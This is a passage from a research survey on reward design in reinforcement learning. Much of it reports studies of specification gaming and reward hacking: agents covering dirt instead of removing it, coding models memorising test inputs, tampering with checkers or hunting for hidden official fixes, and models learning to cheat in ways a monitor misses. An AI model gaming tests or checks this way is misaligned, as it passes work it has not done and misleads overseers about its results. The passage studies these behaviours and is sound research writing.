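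The nine flaws also suggest where a sketch is likely to go wrong. Four of the rewards contained the right quantities with the wrong weights, like a sketch with bad numbers in its holes. Larger networks did worse on the true reward in only one of these. The other five rewards measured the wrong quantity, or the right one in too few places, like a sketch with the wrong events. Larger networks did worse on the true reward in four of those. Nine hand-picked cases can't establish a general rule, and one of the apparently harmless weightings, in the Atari game, also did damage when Pan and colleagues trained for longer.

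Later results are mixed on whether larger or stronger models game the reward more. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) trained language models in an environment with an exploitable check. A model with 1.5 billion parameters cheated 8% of the time, and models with 7 to 8 billion cheated 45–50% of the time. On *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a set of long programming tasks, stronger models showed less sign of gaming than weaker ones.

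These findings are compatible. A more capable agent is better at finding exploits but needs them less often, because it is also better at the intended task. Pan and colleagues' larger networks could get more reward from the exploit than from doing the task as intended. In SpecBench, a correct solution passes every test, and the stronger models could write one more often.

### A robot that covers the dirt

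In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) deliberately built a case of specification gaming, whereas most known cases came to light by accident. The world has 5 by 5 cells, four of them dirty, and a bin. The agent can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, which starts at 20 and can reach 24. The proxy reward is the rise in this count, and the true reward is the number of deliveries to the bin.

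| Policy | Final sensor count | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded, covers dirt | 24.0 | 0 |
| Hand-coded, delivers dirt | 23.9 | 3.6 |
| Trained on the proxy | 23 | 0 |
| Trained with a penalty and demonstrations | 23 | 2 |

The hand-coded results are averages over 20 random layouts. The trained agents each had one final run on a single layout.

The two hand-coded policies almost tie, but covering is quicker because it skips the walk to the bin. Discounting therefore makes covering the better policy under the proxy, so the reward is wrong. The agent trained on the proxy also hadn't fully learned to exploit it, since it ended with a lower count than the honest policy usually gets.

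Osei's remedy charges the agent a cost of 1 for each unit of dirt it covers and another 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Any dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has been delivered, covered or kept in hand, so

rise in sensor count = deliveries + cost

The training reward subtracts twice the cost, so the return is deliveries minus cost, ignoring discounting and shaping. Delivering all four units earns 4 and covering all four earns −4. If the reward subtracted less than the cost itself, covering dirt would still earn a small positive return.

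The agent trained this way never covered dirt and delivered two of the four units. Osei says it also never abandoned dirt, but reports a cost of 1, which means it was still holding a unit at the end. Its return was 2 − 1 = 1, well below the 4 for a perfect run, so learning got stuck here. Discounting also shrinks the penalty for holding dirt. With γ = 0.95, a penalty of 2 that is 30 steps away counts for 0.43, less than the 1 earned by picking up the dirt. The network's inputs also don't include the time step, so its actions can't depend on how near the penalty is.

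The experiment doesn't show how much the penalty achieved by itself, because the second agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of honest delivery. In an earlier version, the demonstrations were gradually overwritten and performance fell back towards the first agent's, which suggests that the demonstrations accounted for much of the improvement.

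A penalty leaves the agent free to pay it. Osei also considers a hard constraint that keeps the cost at or below a limit K in every episode, and proves that

deliveries ≥ rise in sensor count − K

Removing the rug alone would give K = 1, because the agent can hold at most one unit when time runs out. A sensor count of 23 would then guarantee at least two deliveries. No penalty can provide as strong a guarantee, but this one is untested because Osei didn't train an agent under the hard constraint. An agent that never moves also satisfies the inequality, since the left side is zero and the right side is at most zero. The constraint therefore makes the score reliable but doesn't make it high, and it works only because Osei knew every exploit in advance.

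### Tests and proof checkers as rewards

The largest use of symbolic rewards today is training language models on tasks that a program can check. In the usual setup for programming, described in *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), the model receives a software project and a description of a fault. Hidden tests, which fail before the repair and should pass after it, determine the reward. No person has to judge each attempt, so developers can run huge numbers of them.

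A test suite constrains the model's answer, but like the DoorKey constraints, it can be satisfied trivially. For example, a program that only stores the expected answers to the tested inputs will pass. A proof checker is stricter, but it doesn't check whether the statement is worth proving.

In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem while training models to write specifications for existing programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, a good specification promises that the result is in the list and that nothing in the list exceeds it. The verifier also accepts an empty specification, which promises only "true", because every program keeps that promise.

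The reward has four stages, and an attempt that fails one stage earns nothing from the later ones:

| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| The output contains usable code | 0.05 |
| The code compiles | 0.15 |
| The program verifies | 0.30 |
| The specification rejects wrong outputs | up to 0.50, in proportion to the share rejected |

An empty specification passes the first three stages and earns 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiles but fails to verify earns 0.20. The training algorithm amplifies this difference because it subtracts the mean reward of eight attempts at the same problem from each attempt's reward, then divides by their standard deviation. If seven serious attempts fail to verify and one empty one verifies, the empty one gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. Huang and colleagues therefore give trivial specifications a reward of zero. In the same group, the empty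 attempt then gets −2.65 and the serious ones get +0.38.

The last stage uses test cases made by running the program and altering its output. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the correct output is 5, and the altered outputs include 3, 14 and 100. A specification that only says "no element exceeds the result" rejects 3 but accepts 14 and 100.

Removing either of the last two stages shows what it prevents. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, dropping the test cases lowered the average share of wrong outputs rejected from 22.2% to 19.1%. Dropping the reward for verification raised that share to 29.4%, but fewer programs verified than before reinforcement learning began. A specification that no output can satisfy would reject every wrong output, but also every right one. With the full reward, the share of attempts that verified on the main benchmark rose from about 5.4% to 10.4% for a 7-billion-parameter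 model. Huang and colleagues didn't test the reward without the rule against trivial specifications, so their case for that rule rests on the arithmetic.

A subtler gap between reward and intent appears when the reward reaches its maximum too early. Huang and colleagues compared their method with an earlier kind of reward, which gives full marks once a specification is provably at least as strong as a reference answer. For a program that searches a list for a name, the reference answer didn't define what a result of "not found" means. The model trained on the earlier reward added a guarantee about only the first item in the list. The resulting specification earned full marks, even though the program could satisfy it and still miss a name further down.

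### How often coding agents cheat

Gui gave nine recent models 20 hard repair tasks from three large open-source projects, with three runs per task. The sandbox had no internet access, and Gui had removed later versions of the code, so the models couldn't find the official repair. Nearly every model looked for it anyway, first in the project's records and then elsewhere on the machine. The models differed in how often they tried and how far they went. The attempts clustered on the hardest tasks and usually began after honest work had stalled. Gui believes the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answers. That is plausible, but the study examined finished models, so it can't confirm this.

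SpecBench, by Zhao and colleagues, has 30 tasks, ranging from a small text parser to an operating system kernel. The agent sees tests of individual features, while hidden tests combine those features. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between the visible and hidden pass rates grew with the size of the program. For the worst tenth of runs, the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code, and in programs above 25,000 lines it reached 100 points. Some of these failures were clearly exploits, such as a 2,900-line program that had memorised the test inputs. In others, features that worked separately failed when combined. An honest programmer of limited ability might produce the same result, so the gap overstates deliberate cheating.

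Benchmarks that count individual exploits report lower rates for the best models. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a sibling model without the same reinforcement learning. The difference suggests that training on checkable rewards encourages cheating, though it comes from only one pair of models. *Countdown-Code* (2026) observed cheating increase during training and found that it carried over to unfamiliar problems. After training, up to 14% of the answers that passed the visible tests on a set of LeetCode programming problems were cheats.

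Independent tests show that newer models differ widely in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI safety evaluation company Gray Swan, measures this in 25 scenarios. In November 2026 the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, but 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against pooling such figures, because memorising tests, tampering with the checker and neglecting unmeasured quality are different behaviours.

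It isn't always clear whether a model has cheated. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which OpenAI's Astra had to show its own ability at chess. Astra used a chess program in all 20 runs. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled out outside help, Astra used one in none of five runs. At least some of the apparent hacking may have come from an ambiguous instruction.

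### How far better checks and constraints help

If these are engineering faults, better checks, penalties and constraints should fix them, and there is good evidence that such measures reduce the problem. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted the solution to a word puzzle among the agent's files and varied how hard it was to reach. The average rate of cheating fell with each increase in difficulty. Two of the five models took the solution every time it was in the open and never when it was harder to reach.

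OpenAI reports that when it ran GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the company's Sol model. The flags cover more than reward hacking, and OpenAI cautions that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

Improvements tend to reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a better reward and a larger model each reduced hacking, but the best combination still had a hacking rate of 11.9%. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models explicit instructions against cheating in cybersecurity exercises. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest wording. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and the instructions made four models cheat more often.

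A penalty applies only when a cheat is detected. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, point out that training against a monitor can therefore teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The penalty lowers the return of detected cheating below that of honest work but leaves the return of undetected cheating unchanged. Their alternative to penalties confines what the model learns from a detected cheat to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. This also removed some cheats that the monitor had missed, though so far only in small models with simple monitors.

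Rejecting a cheat may also come too late when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a new problem with an empty shared record (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work).

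Hard constraints remove the need to detect the exploits they cover. Gui's sandbox prevented every model from obtaining the official repair. But the models kept searching for it, and on a developer's own computer they could have accessed other projects and stored passwords.

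## How can the missing reward values be found?

One way is to infer the missing values from recordings of an expert doing the task. Another is to calculate which values would help a particular learner most at its current stage of training.

### What demonstrations add to the constraints

The DoorKey constraints allow a wide range of reward values, and multiplying any permitted set by a thousand gives another permitted set. A demonstration, a recorded trajectory of an expert, helps to choose among these sets. If the expert fetches the key, unlocks the door and walks to the goal, the right values should explain why the expert did this instead of standing still.

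Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring rewards from behaviour. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it as inherently ill-posed because several reward functions may lead to the same optimal policy. In their 2022 follow-up, Zhou and Li define a solution as a valid set of values under which no policy earns more than the expert on average, a definition that the all-zero reward also meets.

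The algorithm in the 2021 paper by Zhou and Li relies on a stronger assumption, which links rewards to probabilities:

p(τ | l) ∝ p(τ) × exp(l(τ))

Here τ is a trajectory, l is a reward program with all its holes filled, and l(τ) is the total reward it gives to τ. The factor p(τ) accounts for the randomness of the environment. For a given p(τ), each extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. With the example values from DoorKey, completing the task earns 1.7 and stopping after picking up the key earns 0.2, so the first trajectory is about 4.5 times as likely as the second if p(τ) is the same for both. If the expert nearly always finishes, larger rewards fit better. Setting every reward to zero fits badly, because the formula then describes an expert who acts at random.

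Demonstrations can therefore determine the scale of the rewards, which the constraints leave open. They provide less information about mistakes. If an expert never drops an unused key, the demonstrations give little indication of how large the penalty for dropping it should be, and the constraint helps to set that penalty.

### Zhou and Li's algorithm

The aim is to find a program whose predicted trajectories match the demonstrations. Ordinary gradient descent can't adjust the holes directly, because a program contains conditions that switch abruptly as the values change. Zhou and Li instead train three things together:

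- a *sampler*, which is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) probability distribution over the hole values, with a small neural network setting its mean and spread;
- an agent, which learns from the program at the sampler's mean, the most likely program so far;
- a *discriminator*, which uses a second neural network to tell the expert's trajectories from the agent's.

Each round of training has five steps:

1. The agent plays a batch of episodes.
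2. The most likely program computes the rewards for those episodes, and PPO or AGAC updates the agent's policy.
3. The sampler draws 16 sets of hole values, and each of the resulting programs scores the same episodes.
4. The discriminator's network learns to separate the demonstrations from the agent's episodes.
5. The sampler shifts towards the programs that led the discriminator to make mistakes.

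The discriminator compares two rewards for each step, f from its own network and l from the program:

probability that the step is the expert's = exp(f) / (exp(f) + exp(l))

If the two rewards are equal, the probability is one half, so the discriminator does no better than chance. If f is higher by 1, the probability is 0.73. The probability for a whole trajectory is the product of the probabilities for its steps.

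The sampler's score, J_gen, is an average over the programs it draws. Each program contributes the log-probability that the discriminator attributes the agent's trajectories to the expert, plus the log-probability that it attributes the expert's trajectories to the agent. The second term rises when the program gives more reward to the steps in the demonstrations, so the search moves towards programs that reward what the expert does.

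The first part should use the trajectories that each candidate program predicts. Training a separate agent for all 16 programs in every round would take far too long, so the candidates share one agent's episodes. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each trajectory the weight

exp(l(τ)) / π(τ)

where π(τ) is the product of the probabilities with which the agent chose its actions. The algorithm then divides the weights by their sum. Suppose a batch contains one completed episode, with a reward of 1.7 and π(τ) = 0.01, and one that stopped after the key, with a reward of 0.2 and π(τ) = 0.05. The weights are 547 and 24, or 96% and 4% of the total. The environment's own probabilities cancel out, so the designer doesn't need a model of the environment, unlike with the linear program for fast learning.

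However, one or two trajectories can dominate the estimate, and it leaves out trajectories the agent never produces. Zhou and Li prove an error bound for a variant of this estimate, but the bound depends on the square of the smallest trajectory probability. If every action has a probability of at least 0.1, that minimum could be as low as 10⁻⁵⁰ for a 50-step episode. The bound would then require around 10¹⁰⁰ episodes, so the case for the method has to rest on experiments.

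### Constraints as a prior

The constraints enter as a prior, a probability assigned to each program before the algorithm looks at any demonstrations. All valid programs are equally likely, and invalid ones have probability zero. The sampler's full objective is

H(q) + J_c(q) + J_gen(q)

where q is the sampler's distribution. H(q) measures its spread and discourages it from settling on one set of values too early. J_c(q) is the average logarithm of the prior.

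J_c(q) would always be minus infinity if taken literally, because a Gaussian gives every combination of real numbers some chance, including invalid ones, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Zhou and Li replace this term with a penalty. They rewrite each constraint as a quantity that must not exceed zero, such as ?4 + ?5 for the key, and penalize the sampler only when its mean violates the constraint. With a weight of 100 million, the penalty acts almost like a hard limit on the program that trains the agent, but the 16 sampled programs may still violate the constraints.

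Zhou and Li also subtract a learned constant from every step's reward while inferring the holes. They do this because the method tries to make exp(l(τ)) equal a probability, which can't exceed 1, yet a useful program gives positive rewards for keys and doors. They leave the constant out when they train the agent, on the grounds that it is constant. But when an episode ends at the goal, subtracting a constant on every step amounts to a step penalty, which can greatly speed up learning. The agent may thus train on a less helpful reward than the one that explained the demonstrations.

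### Results on the three MiniGrid tasks

Zhou and Li recorded 10 demonstrations in a small version of each task. Their baselines included PPO and AGAC with the default reward, and RIDE, which adds its own exploration rewards to the default. The other two baselines, GAIL and GAN-GCL, learned from demonstrations without a sketch. GAIL trains a policy to imitate the expert, and GAN-GCL infers a neural reward function.

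| Task | Compared with the default reward | With fewer demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 by 8 | High performance with less training than PPO or AGAC | One was enough |
| KeyCorridor | High performance with much less training than AGAC | One was enough |
| ObstructedMaze, two rooms | High performance with less training than AGAC | Little change with six, then a sharp drop |

RIDE, GAIL and GAN-GCL all ended with returns close to zero in DoorKey, and GAIL and GAN-GCL also failed in KeyCorridor. The comparisons with GAIL and GAN-GCL are unequal because these two imitation methods had to learn from 10 recordings what the sketch and constraints supplied in advance. The experiments with random valid values kept the sketch the same, so they are better evidence that the inferred values matter.

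Zhou and Li then kept the inferred programs fixed and used them to train new agents on larger maps: a 16 by 16 DoorKey grid, 10 by 10 and 16 by 16 versions of KeyCorridor, and a nine-room ObstructedMaze. These agents again did better with less training than agents with the default reward. This transfer is plausible because the programs refer to events, such as unlocking a door, that have the same meaning on any map, instead of referring to positions.

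In KeyCorridor, though, the hole values fix how many doors can earn the agent a reward before it finds the key. Zhou and Li expect the program to transfer if the number of doors doesn't change too much. If values inferred in a small corridor reward only two doors, an agent in a much longer corridor gets no further guidance after the second.

### The hierarchical Bayesian method

The 2021 algorithm puts the program inside the discriminator. This is awkward because the program can compute a reward only from a whole trajectory, while neural networks train most easily on small batches of separate steps. For their symbolic reward machines, Zhou and Li put a neural reward function between the demonstrations and the holes.

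They treat the machine's reward as a noisy signal. The reward that explains the expert's behaviour is the machine's output plus random noise, with the same noise added to every step of a trajectory. The network's reward f then has two objectives, to separate the expert's steps from the agent's and to stay close to the machine's reward l. The second objective is a penalty proportional to

Σ (l − f)²

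summed over the steps. The sampler no longer has to fool a discriminator. It only looks for hole values that make this sum small while meeting the constraints.

Finding values for the holes becomes a form of curve fitting. Suppose the network gives rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on three occasions when the agent picks up the key. A hole with one fixed value can't match all three, and the value with the smallest squared error is their average, 0.3. The machine also affects the network, because the penalty pulls the network's reward towards zero on steps that the machine doesn't reward. The method is called "hierarchical" because the demonstrations influence the network's rewards, which in turn influence the values of the holes.

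With 10 demonstrations, agents again performed better after less training than with the default reward in the small version of all three tasks. The clearest improvement over 2021 was in ObstructedMaze, where one demonstration was now enough for an average return of at least 0.7. In the two easier tasks, one was enough for 0.8. However, Zhou and Li had changed both the form of the reward and the inference method, so the comparison can't show which change removed the sharp drop. They also note that needing so few demonstrations is not unusual, since GAIL also needs few in some control tasks.

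The evidence on larger maps is less consistent. The main text reports that the inferred machines needed far less training than the default reward in two larger KeyCorridor maps, but the appendix describes the amount of training as comparable in one of them. All the demonstrations came from experts, so these experiments don't show what happens when demonstrations contain mistakes.

### Rewards chosen for the learner's current policy

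A demonstration shows good behaviour regardless of what the learner can already do. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) instead takes the learner's current policy into account. It defines a reward as informative if one update with it would bring that policy closer to a target policy. Devidze's dissertation, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, includes the method as a chapter.

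Simulating the update for every possible reward would be expensive, so Devidze and colleagues derive an approximation. For a learner that looks only one step ahead, the informativeness of a reward R is

I(R) = E[ μ(s) × π(a|s) × (A(s, a) − Ā(s)) × (R(s, a) − R̄(s)) ]

E averages over the states and actions that the learner currently visits. The first two factors are how often the target policy visits the state and how likely the learner is to take the action there. A(s, a) is the action's advantage over following the target policy. If the target is optimal, the advantage is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones. Ā(s) and R̄(s) are the averages of A and R over the learner's choices in that state.

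The last two factors have the same sign when an action that is better than the learner's usual choice also earns more reward than usual. The criterion favours such rewards and gives most weight to actions the learner is likely to take, so a large penalty for an action the learner has already abandoned adds nothing.

Suppose a state has four actions, a1 to a4, with advantages of 0, −1, −3 and −12. Every reward must lie between −1 and 1. The learner starts by choosing at random and then always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, breaking ties at random. In each round, the most informative reward is 1 for actions whose advantage is above the learner's average and −1 for those below it.

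| Round | Actions in use | Average advantage | Action below the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1, a2, a3, a4 | −4 | a4 |
| 2 | a1, a2, a3 | −1.33 | a3 |
| 3 | a1, a2 | −0.5 | a2 |

The very bad action a4 lowers the first average so much that even a3 is above it. Once the learner drops a4, the average rises and a3 falls below it. Only a1 is left after three rounds, which is the slow case. If the three wrong actions each had an advantage of −1, they would all be below the average of −0.75, and the learner would drop them in one round.

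The example depends on the rewards given to abandoned actions. The learner takes these actions with probability zero, so their rewards don't affect the criterion. Devidze and colleagues' general rule, as printed, gives the maximum reward in such a tie, which would bring a4 back in the second round. The learner would then alternate forever between {a1, a2, a3} and {a1, a2, a4}. Their proof avoids this by keeping the reward for abandoned actions at the minimum.

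They prove that, with that choice, the learner reaches the target policy after a number of rounds at most proportional to the number of actions. But a designer who already knows the best action could teach this learner in one round, by giving that action a reward of 1 and the others −1. So the theorem shows that the criterion leads to the target policy, but not that it does so as fast as possible.

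The criterion is more useful when the reward has a fixed structure, as a sketch does, and can't single out the best action in every state. Devidze and colleagues tested it in two small worlds. *Room* is a grid of four rooms, and its reward had 40 numbers, one for each of four actions in each of 10 regions. In *LineK*, an agent on a line must pick up a key before going to the goal, and the reward had 15 numbers. They also required every wrong action to be at least as bad under the new reward as under the original, which keeps the target policy optimal.

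Agents learned good behaviour faster with the adaptive rewards than with the original reward or two designed rewards that stayed fixed. The advantage was larger across a group of five learners with different bad habits, such as often taking a wrong turn at doorways. The rewards normally changed every five episodes, but such frequent changes were apparently unnecessary, since waiting 100 or 1,000 episodes reduced the variation between runs without affecting overall performance.

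Results from an earlier method in the dissertation also support calculating the values instead of setting them by hand. In a version of Room, hand-crafted rewards for five chosen subgoals led to suboptimal behaviour, and calculated rewards for the same subgoals fixed the problem.

All of this requires a teacher who knows a good policy and the value of each action under it. A teacher with that knowledge could often give the policy to the agent, so the method makes more sense when the teacher can't, as with the human learners in educational games whom Devidze and colleagues mention. They also acknowledge that their test environments are simple and that changing rewards could make learning unstable.

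### What the designer still has to supply

Both approaches need someone to write a structure first. Zhou and Li name the effort of creating sketches as the main subject for future work, and recent research has tried to reduce it. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) infers a machine from an optimal policy without being given the rewards or the machine's states. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) also do without event labels. Their method extends particular trajectories when it needs more data, but they demonstrate it only in grid worlds. Krug and Neider's learning algorithm, by contrast, has to observe the rewards.

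In *Beyond Pixels* (2026), a language model proposes the structure of a reward program for a robot, and Bayesian optimisation, a search method that needs few trials, fills in the numbers. Both use the same small set of demonstrations. The program then serves as a potential for reward shaping, so poor numbers can't change the optimal policy. In *GRACE* (2025), language models infer whole reward programs from demonstrations, without a sketch.

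Demonstrations can be hard to obtain too, especially for tasks that nobody can yet do well. *SUN* (2026) asks a language model to set the weights of a robot's reward components before training begins. The instructions forbid the model to add, remove or redefine components, so it only fills in the missing values. Because the system divides the reward by the sum of the weights, only their ratios matter. The model can later revise the weights using measurements of what blocked the robot's progress.

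An agent can also adjust its own reward during training. Some methods change the reward's parameters to raise the agent's return under the original reward. Devidze points out that these methods may fail when the original reward is extremely sparse. ExploRS, the method in Devidze's dissertation, adds a bonus for exploration and sped up learning in small environments with sparse or distracting rewards.

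More demonstrations can't make up for an event that the sketch leaves out. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) warns that a programmatic reward may be precise and still misaligned if its variables miss an important part of the task. Suppose every expert in DoorKey walks around a patch of wet floor. A neural reward function could learn from the recordings to penalise stepping on the patch. The sketch has no event for stepping on it, so none of its five holes can express the penalty, and an agent trained on the inferred reward walks straight across.

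A constraint can also override the demonstrations. If the experts always close the door behind them for fire safety, their demonstrations support a positive reward for closing it. The DoorKey constraints forbid a positive reward because the designer assumed that closing the door was a wasted action. The algorithm will return the best value it can find at or below zero, without reporting that the demonstrations supported a positive one.

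## Can language models write reward programs that work?

Language models can write reward programs that work, but usually only as part of a search that trains agents on many candidate programs and keeps the best one. In the previous section's main method, a person wrote the sketch and an algorithm found the numbers. A language model can write both in one attempt. The resulting program will usually run, but it is much less certain that an agent can learn from it.

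### The generate-and-train loop

Most systems follow the same loop:

1. A language model reads a description of the task, and often the environment's source code, and writes one or more reward programs.
2. Software checks that each program runs.
3. A learning algorithm trains an agent on each program that passes.
4. A task score, a person or another model judges the trained agents.
5. The language model sees how a chosen program did and revises it, and the loop repeats.

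Two systems from 2023 established this approach. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 write 16 programs in each of five rounds. Between rounds, GPT-4 received data on how each component of the best reward had changed during training. The paper reports that Eureka outperformed expert-written rewards on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. That figure seems to include ties, because in the detailed results Eureka matched or beat the experts on 24 of the 29. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) asked people to watch videos of the trained agent and describe what should change. Returning error messages to the language model cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to nearly zero. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, agents did about as well with the generated rewards as with expert-written ones, or better.

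### Eight rewards for pressing a button

Many variants followed, but each used its own tasks, models and training budget. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) uses a benchmark called BIRD to make them comparable. BIRD treats each method as a list of settings for the stages of the loop. Before training, it checks that a reward program parses, has the right inputs and outputs and uses no forbidden commands. The program must also run for one step within 60 seconds and return finite numbers.

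In one round of Eureka on BIRD, the language model wrote eight reward programs for training a robot arm to press a button, and all eight passed the checks. After 1 million steps of PPO training on each, the best agent succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never succeeded.

Some of that gap may be luck, because each reward trained only one agent. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the reward from training luck in the 8 by 8 DoorKey task, using rewards written by Claude Haiku 4.5. The success rate had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points between generated rewards and only 0.3 between repeated training runs. In an experiment that combined five sources of variation in the reward with five in training, the choice of reward accounted for 96% of the variance (uncertainty interval 66% to 100%). Training luck and unexplained variation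 mattered more in continuous-control tasks, which are closer to the button press.

Wang and colleagues found two common faults in programs that had passed their own checks. In *reward flooding*, the agent collects so much reward for intermediate progress that it has little reason to finish. In the other, the program misreads the environment's interface, for example by looking for the key in the wrong part of the observation. Wang and colleagues let the model revise its program up to three times after short training runs, and warned it about the faults these runs suggested.

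| Task | Default reward | One attempt | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 5 by 5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% |
| DoorKey, 8 by 8 | 2.3% | – | 97.6% |
| LavaGap, a short route past lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% |

The generated rewards helped a lot in the larger DoorKey task, where agents rarely succeeded without them. In the two easier tasks, rewards written in a single attempt did worse than the default reward, and in LavaGap even the revised rewards did worse.

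It is less clear that revision caused the improvement, because in these tests only the revision prompt warned the model about common mistakes. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same warnings in both prompts, using three language models and two tasks. None of the six comparisons showed a statistically reliable benefit from revision. Warning the model in advance may explain much of the improvement.

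### Six methods and thirty design choices

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six published methods on 21 tasks from four suites: ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, five control tasks from MuJoCo, four care tasks from Assistax, and two tasks from HumanoidBench, walking and crawling. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Five methods trained 40 agents per search, eight in each of five rounds. The sixth, CARD, trained only four agents per search, and the researchers ran it on only two suites.

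REvolve, which evolves several separate populations of rewards, was the strongest overall, and only on HumanoidBench did RDA beat it. RDA, introduced in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), ranks rewards by showing images of the trained agents to a vision-language model, which can interpret pictures, without access to the benchmark's score. Among the other methods, none consistently beat another by more than the margin of error. CARD did worse than the rest, but by less than one would expect from its much smaller training budget.

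The researchers then tested 30 design choices by adding them to Eureka, RDA and CARD on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt;
- judging each agent at the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward, instead of at the end;
- summarising the feedback for the language model;
- ranking rewards by task success.

With 30 comparisons at the usual 95% level, about one choice would appear to help by chance. Choices without a clear benefit included showing the model the environment's source code, giving it tips on reward design and reporting on each component of the reward. The last result is surprising, because Ma and colleagues found that Eureka's average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6% without such reports. Newer models may need these reports less, but the BIRD experiments did not test this, because they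 did not vary the model that wrote the rewards.

With a budget of 16 candidate rewards, revising over several rounds also made little difference on seven of the ten Meta-World tasks, compared with having Eureka write all 16 at once. Revision did help on three harder tasks (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), where writing all 16 at once gave the worst results.

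### Later rounds mostly retune coefficients

Performance on BIRD improved less with each round. The researchers think this is because most generated rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. A reward that Eureka wrote for turning an object in a robot hand has this form:

0.5 × rotation reward + 0.3 × distance reward − 0.2 × spin penalty

The model writes something like a sketch in the first round and then spends the later rounds changing the numbers in its holes.

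*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measures the EPIC distance between the best reward from each revision round and the *reference reward* supplied with the benchmark. EPIC distance ignores differences in scale and potential-based shaping. It is 0 for rewards with the same optimal policies and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. On Meta-World, three of the four methods tested had distances of about 0.2, so the model's rewards were already fairly similar to the expert-written reference rewards. Over five rounds of revision, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10.

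The distance also barely correlated with the agents' performance ranking on the benchmark (−0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on MuJoCo). This may be because the researchers measured distance on the states a competent agent visits. Two rewards can be similar on those states and still give very different guidance to an agent that has just started learning, which spends most of its time in other states.

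Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MLREF* that rewriting the whole program each round loses good components, which makes performance swing. MLREF stores components separately and weights them by the language model's assessment of their relevance and by how closely each component's reward tracked task performance during training. If every new version does clearly worse than the best so far, MLREF goes back to the previous set. On 17 tasks it beat earlier methods by 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation, with smaller swings between rounds. However, tracking performance can be a misleading basis for weights, since a component's reward can rise simply because a better agent earns more of it, even if the component did nothing to help the agent learn.

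### What a simple recipe achieved

The BIRD researchers also tried combining simple choices. Starting from RDA, they tested 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks and stopped when one beat RDA's success rate by 21 percentage points. This recipe, ERA-U, makes five additions:

- The language model explains its design before writing the code.
- The system judges each agent at its best point under its own reward.
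- The vision-language model gives a continuous score.
- It sees numerical data about the environment as well as images.
- A new reward replaces the current one only if it scores higher.

A second recipe, ERA-S, ranks rewards by the reference reward, or by task success on Meta-World, and is otherwise identical.

ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second over all 21 tasks, and the order stayed the same when the tasks used to develop them were excluded. ERA-S clearly beat REvolve, and ERA-U clearly beat RDA. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that ERA-U ranks above every supervised method except REvolve, which probably means that its lead over REvolve was within the margin of error. ERA-S had the highest average on only 9 of the 20 tasks left after excluding one that every method solved.

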